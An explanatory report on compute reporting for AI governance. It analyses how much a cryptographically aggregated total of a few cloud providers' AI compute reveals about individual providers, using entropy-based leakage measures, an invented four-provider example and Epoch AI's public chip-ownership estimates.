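# What an aggregate compute figure reveals when only a few large cloud providers contribute

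## Why a total over three or four cloud providers can expose one of them

In AI policy, compute means the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it is in large data centres, and a few companies own most of those. Compute reporting means telling a government how much of this capacity exists, where it is, or how much of it a particular customer has used. Officials can find and count computing hardware more easily than the other ingredients of AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds that very few firms can supply compute on the scale that the most advanced models need, so a regulator has only a few companies to deal with.

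Suppose a regulator asks four cloud providers for their combined capacity and promises that nobody, including the regulator, will see any individual figure. Cryptography can produce the total while keeping each figure hidden. But a provider that learns the total can subtract its own figure to get the combined capacity of the other three, and with so few companies left, that may reveal a good deal about a competitor.

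### What governments have required and what researchers propose

Some laws already impose duties on developers based on the compute used to train individual models. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting from developers who train models with more than 10²⁶.

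The United States briefly went further with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes. The order also required compute providers to declare the location and computing power of each large cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed regular surveys to implement the order. The draft rule would have required companies to report every quarter on fast-networked clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and on their plans for the following six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

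Researchers have proposed broader duties for cloud providers. Heim and colleagues want providers to record who their large customers are and how much compute each one uses. Providers already hold most of this information for billing, and would give it to the government when the law required. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that each provider calculate the compute it has supplied to each customer and report it twice a year to the Bureau or to an accredited auditor. Providers would multiply a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the running time and the number of chips.

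Both proposals concern records that a single company holds, but a regulator might also want a figure for the whole industry. Heim and colleagues argue that aggregated, anonymised usage data would help governments follow trends in AI development and respond to unequal access or market monopolisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that states may need to check that the use of all known AI data centres is accounted for. A national total would be a natural figure to check against.

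A developer who wants to stay below a reporting threshold can also split its work among several providers, each of which then sees only its own part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation of billing records, because they cover only one company. Heim and colleagues, like Avellar and Grunewald, respond by calling for a way to share information between providers.

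In some cases a regulator could manage with less than a total. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes hypothetical technology that would let a regulator learn only whether a computation complied with the rules, "perhaps just a single bit of information". Cloud providers could similarly compute a threshold bit together, which would show only whether their total exceeds a set level.

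Either arrangement has to overcome the providers' habit of treating their own figures as trade secrets. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, finds that companies rarely disclose how many Nvidia chips they buy. They publish their capital spending but do not say how much of it goes to AI. Meta made a partial exception in January 2024, when it announced plans to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, but it never confirmed whether it had done so. The providers' motive for secrecy is probably commercial, since a rival that knew a provider's capacity could judge how much the provider had left to offer the next large customer and bid accordingly. Heim and colleagues warn that exchanging details of training runs and clients may also raise antitrust problems.

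### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic procedure that reveals the sum of several private figures and nothing else about them. It is a form of secure multi-party computation, which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrates with a vote in which participants jointly compute the outcome without showing one another their ballots. For a compute total, each provider could split its figure into pieces that look random on their own and send them to different computers. Each computer adds up the pieces it holds, and combining those subtotals gives the sum. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a design for data markets, includes a version that releases the result only if enough participants have taken part. There is no public record of a regulator using such a system on the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that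 run computing at the largest scale.

The procedure provides what *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls input privacy, meaning that the people or machines that process the data cannot see it. Output privacy is a separate property, which holds when the recipient of the result cannot work backwards from it to the data. The paper compares the two to sending a letter, where the envelope stops the postal service from reading the contents, but only the writer, by leaving things out, can stop the recipient from learning them. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the same distinction to AI and lists secure multi-party computation under input privacy. Its main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to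 the answer so that no single contributor's data changes it much.

Cryptographers deliberately leave output privacy out of their definition of security. They usually define security by comparing a protocol with an imaginary trusted helper who collects everyone's figures, adds them up in private and returns only the total. The protocol is secure if a participant could have simulated everything it saw from its own input and the total alone. The definition therefore permits any deduction a participant can make from those two things, since it could have made the same deduction with the helper. When several participants collude, the definition treats them as one participant who holds all their inputs. Even a flawless security proof doesn't show what a competitor will be able to infer about a provider once the total is released.

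### What each observer can subtract

How much an observer can infer from the total depends on what else they know. An outsider, such as an analyst or journalist, who sees a published total *S* over *n* providers has one equation with *n* unknowns. The regulator has the same equation but may also hold other records, such as cluster declarations.

A rival contributor is better placed, because it knows one of the terms. Write *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*ₙ for the providers' figures, and let provider 2 be the curious one. It computes

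*S* − *x*₂ = the sum of everyone else's figures.

If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exactly. With three contributors, the subtraction gives a company the sum of its two rivals' figures, and with four, the sum of three.

If *k* of the *n* contributors pool their figures and subtract them from the total, they learn the sum of the other *n* − *k* figures. When *n* − 1 of them pool, they learn the last company's figure exactly. This is true whether the total covers four companies or fifty, but three companies can agree to pool their figures far more easily than forty-nine can.

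Totals for a single customer, which would help to catch developers who split their work across providers, are riskier still, because few providers serve any one developer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic has obtained its compute primarily from Amazon and Google. If Amazon saw a secure total of Anthropic's usage across all clouds, it could subtract its own part to estimate what Google had supplied. Including providers that supplied nothing would not hide Google's figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that SpaceX now also rents some capacity to Anthropic, but this would make Amazon's estimate too high only by the amount SpaceX supplied.

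### How few companies hold the compute

A few companies would also account for most of an industry-wide total. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a lower figure for the five, about two-thirds, up from around 60%, and does not explain the difference.

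These shares are measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their peak speed at low-precision arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion does not account for how well a chip performs on a particular job. The ownership figures are estimates based on chip sellers' revenue, company statements and analysts' reports.

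Some companies own large amounts of compute but don't rent it out. According to Epoch AI, Meta has no cloud division, so a total restricted to cloud providers would leave four of the five large contributors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three biggest clouds overall, and Epoch AI thinks they are almost certainly the three biggest for AI. A regulator would therefore have to say whether the total counts chips owned, capacity offered to customers or computation carried out, because the choice affects how many companies contribute to it.

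### Four invented providers

In an invented example, four cloud providers contribute to a total of 13.0 million H100-equivalents: A has 5.0 million, B has 3.5 million, C has 2.5 million and D has 2.0 million. For scale, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a little less than D's fleet. B is a rival that wants to know A's figure. C and D are spectators, meaning they are neither observer nor target. B doesn't know their figures, which helps to hide A's.

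| Who is looking | What they can subtract | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider or a regulator with no other data | nothing | A + B + C + D = 13.0 |
| D alone | 2.0 | A + B + C = 11.0 |
| B alone | 3.5 | A + C + D = 9.5 |
| B and C together | 6.0 | A + D = 7.0 |
| B, C and D together | 8.0 | A = 5.0 |

B, the second-largest provider, is better placed than D to estimate A's compute, because it can subtract a larger known figure from the total. Working alone, B is left with 9.5 for A, C and D combined. Many splits would fit that number. The actual split is 5.0 for A, 2.5 for C and 2.0 for D, but 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 would also fit, and B cannot tell from the total alone which is right.

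But B can rearrange the remainder:

A = 9.5 − (C + D).

B's uncertainty about A now equals its uncertainty about C and D combined. If B knew only that C + D was between 3.0 and 6.0, it would place A between 3.5 and 6.5. If it could narrow C + D to between 4.0 and 5.0, it would place A between 4.5 and 5.5, within 10% of the true value, without learning anything about A directly. B could look for such a range in public estimates of the providers' sizes.

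Adding many small providers to the total does little to protect A. Suppose ten more companies join with 0.1 each, raising the total to 14.0 and B's remainder to 10.5. An official applying a minimum-participant rule, which blocks any total with too few contributors, would now count fourteen companies instead of four, but the ten newcomers together contribute only 1.0. If B misjudged their combined size by a fifth, its estimate of A would move by 0.2, and most of its uncertainty would still come from C and D.

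## Numerical studies of what a single total gives away

After B subtracts its own 3.5 million from the total, it is as uncertain about A as about C and D combined. How much the total helped depends on how uncertain B was beforehand. Researchers use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, to compare B's uncertainty before and after it learns the total.

### Entropy and the leakage of a sum

Suppose an observer gives each possible value *x* of an unknown quantity *X* a probability *p*(*x*). The Shannon entropy of *X* is

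*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

An observer who considers sixteen values equally likely has an entropy of 4 bits, because four well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. Entropy is zero if the observer already knows the value. Leakage is how much the observer's entropy about the target's figure falls when the total is released, so narrowing sixteen equally likely values to eight equally likely ones leaks 1 bit.

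*T* is the target's figure and *S* is the sum of the spectators' figures. After subtracting its own figure from the total, the observer knows *T* + *S*. The leakage is *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *T* + *S*), where the vertical bar means "given".

This can be worked out by counting the uncertainty about *T* and *T* + *S* together in two ways. If the observer learned *T* first, only *S* would remain unknown, so the joint uncertainty is *H*(*T*) + *H*(*S*), provided that the target's figure and the spectators' are independent. If the observer learned *T* + *S* first, the joint uncertainty would be *H*(*T* + *S*) + *H*(*T* | *T* + *S*). The two counts must agree, which gives

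leakage = *H*(*T* + *S*) − *H*(*S*).

The leakage is therefore the uncertainty that the target adds to the spectators' sum. When that sum is already very uncertain, adding *T* hardly increases the uncertainty, and the observer learns little about *T*. With no spectators, *H*(*S*) is zero and the observer learns *T* exactly.

For quantities that vary continuously, the corresponding measure is differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral. A normal (bell-curve) distribution with variance σ² has a differential entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Suppose the observer's uncertainty about the target and each of *n* spectators is normal, with the same variance, and that all the figures are independent. Variances of independent quantities add, so *S* has variance *n*σ² and *T* + *S* has variance (*n* + 1)σ². Subtracting one entropy from the other leaves

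leakage = ½ log₂((*n* + 1)/*n*).

The variance cancels out, so the leak depends only on the number of spectators. B has two, C and D, so the total leaks ½ log₂(3/2), or about 0.29 bits, about A to B. This reduces the standard deviation of B's estimate of A by 18%, for example from 1.0 million to about 0.82 million H100-equivalents.

### The average-salary study

Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, applied this measure to average salaries. Their example came from surveys of the gender pay gap in Boston. The surveys' designers had recommended at least five contributors without calculating how much a total from five contributors would reveal. An average reveals exactly as much as a sum if everyone knows how many people contributed, since anyone can multiply the average by that number to get the sum.

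The studies divide the contributors into attackers, who pool what they know, targets and spectators. This division and the entropy measure come from Patrick Ah-Fat and Michael Huth of Imperial College London. Ah-Fat and Huth (2018) point out in *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* that cryptographers call whatever a participant can deduce from the output "acceptable information flow", and so largely ignore it. In 2017 Ah-Fat and Huth had proposed measuring it with Shannon entropy, from either the attacker's side or the target's. The attacker's measure averages over all the figures the target might hold. The target's measure takes the target's actual figure as given and averages over what the attackers might submit.

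Baccarini and colleagues chose the attacker's measure because the designer of a computation has to judge its safety before anyone supplies a figure. The target's measure also has a drawback, since a company that calculated its own risk and then declined to take part might reveal information by declining.

They first prove that the leakage does not depend on what the attackers submit. The attackers know their own inputs, so those inputs add no uncertainty and drop out of the formula. A provider that reported a false figure would make the total wrong for everyone else, but it would learn no more about its rivals than if it had reported honestly. In the invented example, B can still estimate a rival's figure more closely than D can, but only because the spectators B has to allow for are smaller.

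The study then calculated the leakage about a single target as the number of spectators grew, for four distributions:

- uniform, where every whole number in a range is equally likely;
- Poisson, a standard model for counts;
- normal;
- log-normal, a skewed distribution with a long upper tail that economists use for salaries, with its parameters taken from real salary data.

No exact formula exists for a sum of log-normal quantities, so Baccarini and colleagues approximated it with another log-normal. The four curves were close with three spectators and nearly identical from four onwards. The researchers attribute this to the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution whatever their individual distributions. Widening or narrowing the distributions barely changed the leakage in bits, as the normal formula predicts.

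To make the results easier to explain to contributors, they also expressed the leakage as a percentage of the target's original entropy. With an original entropy of about 3 bits, as in the salary data, five spectators kept the loss below 5% and 24 kept it below 1%. The normal formula gives a consistent result for five spectators, a leakage of 0.13 bits, which is a little over 4% of 3 bits.

They nevertheless recommend 6 and 25 participants, counting the targeted participant and the spectators but not the attackers. A total with one curious contributor would therefore need 7 contributors to meet the 5% target and 26 to meet the 1% target, more than the four or five companies that hold most AI compute.

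Baccarini and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that all contributors are alike. For normal inputs with different variances the leakage becomes

½ log₂(1 + target's variance / spectators' combined variance).

They tried three groups of contributors whose standard deviations differed by 10% in either direction, and the required numbers of spectators rose from 5 and 24 to 6 and 27. This is a mild test compared with the invented example, where A is two and a half times the size of D.

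### What an insider among four learns

*On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (Sandhu, Mishra and Pathak, June 2026) is mainly about quantum protocols, but it includes an exact calculation of how much a sum reveals about one input, however the sum is computed. The calculation assumes that each contributor holds a whole number from 0 to 99, with every number equally likely. The sum then leaks 0.721 bits about one contributor when there are two in all, 0.316 bits with three, 0.163 with five and 0.076 with ten.

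These figures assume an observer who contributes nothing to the total. If B is one of four providers, it can subtract its own compute to get the sum of the other three, and it learns 0.316 bits about A, slightly more than the 0.29 bits in the normal model. If there are only three providers, subtracting leaves the sum of two, and B learns 0.721 bits.

| Spectators | Contributors, counting the observer | Leakage in bits, normal model | Leakage in bits, uniform inputs (Sandhu and colleagues) | Observer's standard deviation afterwards, normal model |
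|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.721 | 71% of what it was |
| 2 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.316 | 82% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.163 | 89% |
| 9 | 11 | 0.08 | 0.076 | 95% |

The formula based on the normal distribution is inaccurate with one spectator but accurate to within 2% with four or more. In larger groups the leakage is roughly 0.72 divided by the number of contributors to the sum, so doubling the group halves it. The leakage falls slowly, from 0.037 bits at twenty contributors to 0.015 at fifty. Widening the range of possible inputs doesn't help either. Sandhu and colleagues found that with five or more contributors the leakage changed by less than 3% between inputs of 0 or 1 and inputs of up to 999.

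### Running the computation twice

The organisers of the Boston survey repeated it with a larger group, so Baccarini and colleagues also calculated what two averages reveal together. They assumed that inputs were normally distributed, that each run had the same number of spectators, and that nobody's figure changed between runs. They varied the share of spectators who took part both times.

A target who takes part in both runs is safer when more of the spectators stay. If they all stay, the second total is the same as the first and reveals nothing new. A target who takes part in only one run is safer when fewer spectators stay, because the difference between the totals then includes spectators' figures as well as the target's. The two risks are equal when half the spectators stay. In that case the second run adds about 30% to the loss from the first, and the increase is similar for groups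 of 6, 10 and 24 spectators.

Away from the halfway point, one kind of target does worse. With ten spectators in each run, the extra loss was as follows.

| Share of spectators who stay | Extra loss if the target takes part once | Extra loss if the target takes part twice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| 60% | 52.3% | 23.5% |

An organiser who can only keep the overlap between 40% and 60% should therefore allow for about 1.5 times the loss of a single run. This raises the required number of spectators from 5 and 24 to 7 and 33. Adding the target gives the 8 and 34 participants that Baccarini and colleagues recommend for repeated runs. For three or four runs, they found it best for any two runs to share about a third of their spectators.

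If only the target drops out and all the spectators stay, an observer can subtract the second total from the first to get the target's exact figure, however many spectators there are. The paper gives the target's remaining entropy as zero, but its own formula for the loss goes to infinity, which is correct for a continuous quantity known exactly.

A survey organiser in a large city can recruit new employers to keep the overlap in participants near half, but a regulator of cloud providers has no comparable pool of new companies to recruit, so the same few would appear in every total. This is harmless while they all take part and nothing changes, but it exposes any company that leaves. The study's figures also stop applying once contributors' inputs have changed significantly between runs, so for growing fleets of AI chips, they would describe two totals taken weeks apart better than two taken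 a year apart.

### Whether low leakage carries over to cloud providers

In the first version of their salary study, Baccarini and colleagues advised that "the information disclosure is low even with a few participants". They left that sentence out of the 2024 versions but still argue that the leakage is always small. The largest leakage they found, across all the distributions, was about 0.7 bits, and they conclude from this that an adversary "cannot learn even a single bit of target's salary".

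That conclusion is true only on average. Suppose B knew only that A, C and D each had between 0 and 5 million H100-equivalents, with every value equally likely. Averaged over all possible totals, B would learn about 0.32 bits about A. But suppose the remainder came to 12.5 million. The three rivals would then be only 2.5 million short of their combined maximum of 15 million, so A must have at least 2.5 million. B would learn 1.28 bits about A, four times the average. A remainder at least that extreme, high or low, would occur about 4% of the time.

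The salary study contains a sign of the same problem. When Baccarini and colleagues calculated the target's measure for inputs between 0 and 15, inputs in the middle of the range kept more of their protection than those near either end. The largest cloud provider's figure is by definition at one end. This effect does not appear in the normal model, because in it every possible total narrows the observer's estimate by the same amount.

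The percentages are even less transferable than the bits. Changing the unit of measurement adds a constant to differential entropy. This constant cancels in the leakage, which is a difference between two entropies, but remains in the original entropy, which is the denominator of the percentage. If B's standard deviation for A is one million H100-equivalents, the original entropy is about 2.0 bits measured in millions and about 22.0 bits measured in single chips. A leakage of 0.29 bits is therefore a 14% loss in the first unit and a 1.3% loss in the second. Measured in tens of millions, the original entropy is negative, so the percentage is meaningless.

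The number of spectators needed for a 1% loss therefore depends on the unit of measurement, falling from 35 if the regulator counts in millions to 3 if it counts in single chips. Baccarini and colleagues found a similar drop when normal and Poisson inputs with 5.5 bits of original entropy needed only 3 and 13 spectators instead of 5 and 24. They correctly attributed this to the inputs' higher original entropy, but for the normal inputs, a smaller unit of measurement would have produced the same improvement without protecting anyone.

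The study acknowledges that bits have a drawback of their own, because Shannon entropy treats learning the leading digit of a salary the same as learning the last one, although the leading digit is far more useful to know. Ah-Fat and Huth extended their measure to handle such cases. One extension uses min-entropy, which depends only on the observer's chance of guessing the exact value in one try. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) adopts min-entropy as the usual choice in cryptography. Baccarini and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with min-entropy. For Poisson inputs, the losses came closer to the Shannon figures as the inputs grew larger and more spread out.

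G-entropy, the more useful extension for a commercial rival, lets the analyst decide how much each guess is worth, including guesses that are only nearly right. Suppose B needs only to estimate A's figure to within half a million H100-equivalents, which is 10% of the true value. If B's initial uncertainty is normal with a standard deviation of one million, its best guess has a 38% chance of being that close. Seeing the total raises the chance to 46%, a modest gain that supports the reassurance to this extent. But leakage measures only what the total adds. If other sources had already reduced B's standard deviation to half a million, the same 0.29 bits would reduce it to about 0.41 million and raise the chance of being that close from 68% to 78%.

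All these results also assume that the contributors' figures are independent, which is doubtful for companies that buy similar chips and respond to the same demand. Suppose B's uncertainties about A, C and D are normal and equal, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. B can then take a high total as a sign that all three rivals have built more than it expected, and the leakage about A rises from 0.29 to 0.79 bits. The leakage could instead fall if the providers are competing for a fixed supply of chips, because more for one means less for the others. A correlation of −0.25 would reduce it to 0.13 bits. Neither the salary study nor the 2026 calculation covers such cases, and the proof that an attacker's own input makes no difference also assumes independence.

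The least realistic assumption is that the observer cannot tell the contributors apart, since cloud providers all know more than that about their competitors. If B had the same expectations of A, C and D, its best estimate for each would be a third of the remaining 9.5 million, or about 3.2 million, well short of A's actual 5.0 million. Under Baccarini and colleagues' formula for unequal variances, anything that narrows B's uncertainty about C and D, such as a published estimate of their market shares, increases what the total reveals about A.

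## What public estimates of market share add

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* is free to download and estimates how many AI chips each large provider owns. B can therefore start with a separate estimate and margin of error for each of its rivals, A, C and D, instead of treating them as alike.

### How Epoch AI divides the chips among their owners

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each seller has sold and then divides them among the buyers. Most of the world's AI compute comes from Nvidia's chips, so most of Epoch AI's *Methodology* is about Nvidia's customers.

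Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers combined, but not what each one buys. Cloud providers accounted for roughly 45% in the quarter ending July 2024, and large cloud providers for about 50% in several later quarters. Epoch AI takes this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia instead reported slightly over 50% for its top five customers, which include Meta. The share hardly changed even though the group now included another large buyer, so the original four must have lost share.

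These disclosures already combine figures for four or five companies. Microsoft knows what it has paid for Nvidia's chips, so it could subtract its own share from the 50% to get a rough combined share for the other three.

Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to split the total. Bloomberg estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft supplied 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google's parent company 5.6%. The research firm Omdia instead estimated the number of chips for each company in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI averages the two sets of estimates and converts them to shares of data-centre revenue, which gives Microsoft 21%, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

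Epoch AI then checks the shares against capital spending, which the companies do publish. The check works best for Microsoft and Meta because both depend mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, the fraction of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was expanding rapidly, apparently because of AI. Epoch AI considers this unlikely and raises Meta's share to about 13%. The check is less useful for Google and Amazon because both have large chip programmes of their own, and Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses.

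Converting revenue into chip counts also requires a price adjustment. Hyperscalers seem to pay 5% to 10% less than other customers, so Epoch AI credits them with 3% to 6% more chips than their spending would buy at the average price. Chips that a company designs for itself are easier to assign, and through 2025 Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for them. It publishes the median result and, for many figures, a range that contains 90% of the results.

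### The estimates and their margins of error

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft owned just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The four invented providers, with 2.0 to 5.0 million each, are therefore realistic in size.

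TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. If the errors are roughly normal, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.43 million, or 11% of the estimate.

The margin is much narrower for CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (range 811,000 to 866,000), which implies a standard deviation of about 2%. CoreWeave published its chip counts for 2022 to 2024 when it filed to go public, and it reported its power capacity in every quarter of 2025.

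### Revenue, chips owned and compute used

Market share in cloud computing usually means share of revenue. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) measures what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure, which includes rented computing, platforms for running software and privately hosted clouds. The market reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). The table shows Synergy's revenue shares beside Epoch AI's estimates.

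| Company | AI chips owned, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2025 | Cloud revenue share, third quarter of 2025 | Cloud revenue share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | about 9% | 13% | 16% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | about 9% | 29% | 26% |
| Meta | about 2.3 | about 13% | no cloud business | no cloud business |
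| Oracle | just over 1 | 7–8% | 3% | 4% |

Amazon's cloud revenue in late 2025 was more than twice Google's, yet Google owned about twice as much AI compute. An observer who knew Amazon's compute figure of 2.5 million and assumed that compute is proportional to cloud revenue would have estimated about 1.1 million for Google, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate.

Cloud revenue covers far more than AI, and it leaves out chips that a company keeps for its own products. It can also include income from chips the company doesn't own. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% during the year, which would raise a provider's revenue even if it added no chips.

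Even the revenue figures are not always comparable. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives Microsoft's revenue as $39.3 billion, for a division called Intelligent Cloud that includes its Azure cloud service. For the next quarter, Haranas gives $33.2 billion, for Azure alone. Azure had grown by 48% in a year, but comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that Microsoft's cloud business had shrunk by 16% in three months.

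The number of chips a company owns is also a poor guide to how many it is using, because new chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI calculates that if the delay is one quarter, Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, out of the 5 million it owned. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which would be about 2 million of the 4 million running. Google could therefore truthfully contribute 5, 4 or 2 million to a total, depending on what the regulator asked for.

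How a company divides its chips internally is even harder to estimate from outside. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Relative to the estimate, that range is much wider than the one for Google's TPUs.

### How B combines its estimates with the total

Suppose that B has put together the following estimates from sources like these, in millions of H100-equivalents:

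- A: 4.6 ± 0.6
- C: 2.6 ± 0.3
- D: 2.0 ± 0.3

The ± figures are standard deviations, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Each standard deviation is between 12% and 15% of its estimate, slightly more than Epoch AI's margin for Google's TPUs.

Before the total comes out, B expects its three rivals to have 4.6 + 2.6 + 2.0 = 9.2 between them. The total shows that they have 9.5, so B's estimates were too low by a combined 0.3. B then has to decide how much of this to add to each estimate.

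Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, divides the 0.3 in proportion to the variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations. A's variance is 0.36, and C's and D's are 0.09 each, for a total of 0.54. A's share is 0.36/0.54, or two-thirds, so B adds 0.2 to its estimate of A and 0.05 to each of the others. Its new estimate of A is 4.8, which is closer to the true value of 5.0.

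The uncertainty about A falls as well. For independent normal errors,

new variance of A = (A's variance × spectators' combined variance) / (sum of the two).

This gives 0.36 × 0.18 / 0.54 = 0.12, and the square root of 0.12 is about 0.35. B's estimate of A goes from 4.6 ± 0.6 to 4.8 ± 0.35. The leakage is ½ log₂(0.36/0.12), or about 0.79 bits. When B was equally uncertain about all three rivals, the same kind of total leaked only 0.29 bits. B's chance of estimating A to within half a million rises from 60% to 85%.

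B learns much less about C. Its error in estimating C's figure shrinks only from 0.30 to 0.27, a leakage of 0.13 bits. B learns most from the total about the rival whose figure it was least sure of, which will be the largest rival if B's percentage errors for its rivals are similar.

Public estimates also help people who have no figure of their own to subtract from the total. An analyst with the same estimates as B, plus an estimate of 3.5 ± 0.4 for B, could use the published total of 13.0 to reduce the error on A from 0.6 to 0.42, a leakage of 0.52 bits.

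### Why well-known spectators give little protection

If B knew C and D to ± 0.1 each, their combined variance would be only 0.02. B would then attribute almost all of the missing 0.3 to A and estimate A at 4.88 ± 0.14. The leakage would be about 2.1 bits, even though the total, the number of contributors and B's earlier knowledge of A would be unchanged.

Errors of ±0.1 are about 4% of C's estimate and 5% of D's. These errors are smaller than those in Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs but larger than those in its estimate for CoreWeave. A cloud provider that competes with C and D for customers and buys from the same suppliers might well make better estimates than an outside research group.

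The next table compares these two cases with two others. In one, ten small companies join the total, and B can estimate each to within ± 0.02. In the other, A has a single spectator, but B knows its size only to within ± 1.0. In all four cases, B starts with an estimate of 4.6 ± 0.6 for A.

| Spectators | B's uncertainty about their combined figure | B's error on A afterwards | Leakage about A in bits |
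|---|---|---|---|
| C and D, ± 0.3 each | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| C and D, ± 0.1 each | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.12 |
| C and D, ± 0.3 each, and ten small companies, ± 0.02 each | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| One company, ± 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Going from two spectators to twelve reduces the leakage by about 0.01 bits. The formula for equal uncertainties predicts a fall to 0.06 bits, because it assumes each added spectator is as hard to estimate as A. The single company that B knows little about protects A more than the other twelve combined.

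So A's protection depends much more on how uncertain B is about the spectators' figures than on how many spectators there are. A regulator cannot judge this from the list of contributors, and might have to find out what analysts and rivals already believe about each one. A's protection also differs between observers. C knows its own figure exactly, so only its uncertainty about B's and D's figures hides A's.

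### Where the public estimates go wrong

The example assumes that B's errors are independent, but public estimates tend to err in the same direction. Epoch AI derives the five hyperscalers' Nvidia chip counts from one estimate of Nvidia's total sales, so if that estimate is too low, all five counts are probably too low. Epoch AI warns that the uncertainty in its ranges may be correlated. If B's errors on A, C and D had a correlation of 0.5, the total would leak 1.23 bits about A instead of 0.79. Mistakes in dividing Nvidia's sales among the companies lower the correlation. If it were −0.25, the leakage would fall slightly, to 0.74 bits.

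B also can't get a much better estimate by averaging more of the public ones, because some of them share evidence. Epoch AI's figures draw on Bloomberg's and Omdia's, so averaging all three would count some of the same evidence twice. Averaging four estimates would halve the error if they were independent.

B can also go wrong by comparing figures that measure different things. Suppose the regulator's total counts only running chips, B's estimates count all chips owned, and each provider runs 80% of its chips. After subtracting its own running chips from the total, B finds 7.6 million where it expected 9.2 million. If it treats the gap of 1.6 million as an error in its estimates, it will lower its estimate for A to about 3.5 ± 0.35 million. A actually runs 4.0 million chips and owns 5.0 million, so B is wrong on either definition. The size of the gap would at least be a warning, because a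 gap that large should occur only about 3% of the time if the estimates and their margins were sound.

B may not notice that its estimate of the spectators is biased. Suppose B is confident that C and D have 5.0 between them, to within ± 0.14, when they really have 4.5. B then expects a remainder of 9.6 and sees 9.5, which seems to confirm its estimate. B concludes that A has 4.5 ± 0.14, more than three standard deviations below the truth. The formula still gives a leakage of 2.1 bits, because it measures how much more certain B has become, whether or not B is right. A false estimate might benefit A, or it might lead B to undercut A's prices because B wrongly believes that A has little capacity to offer.

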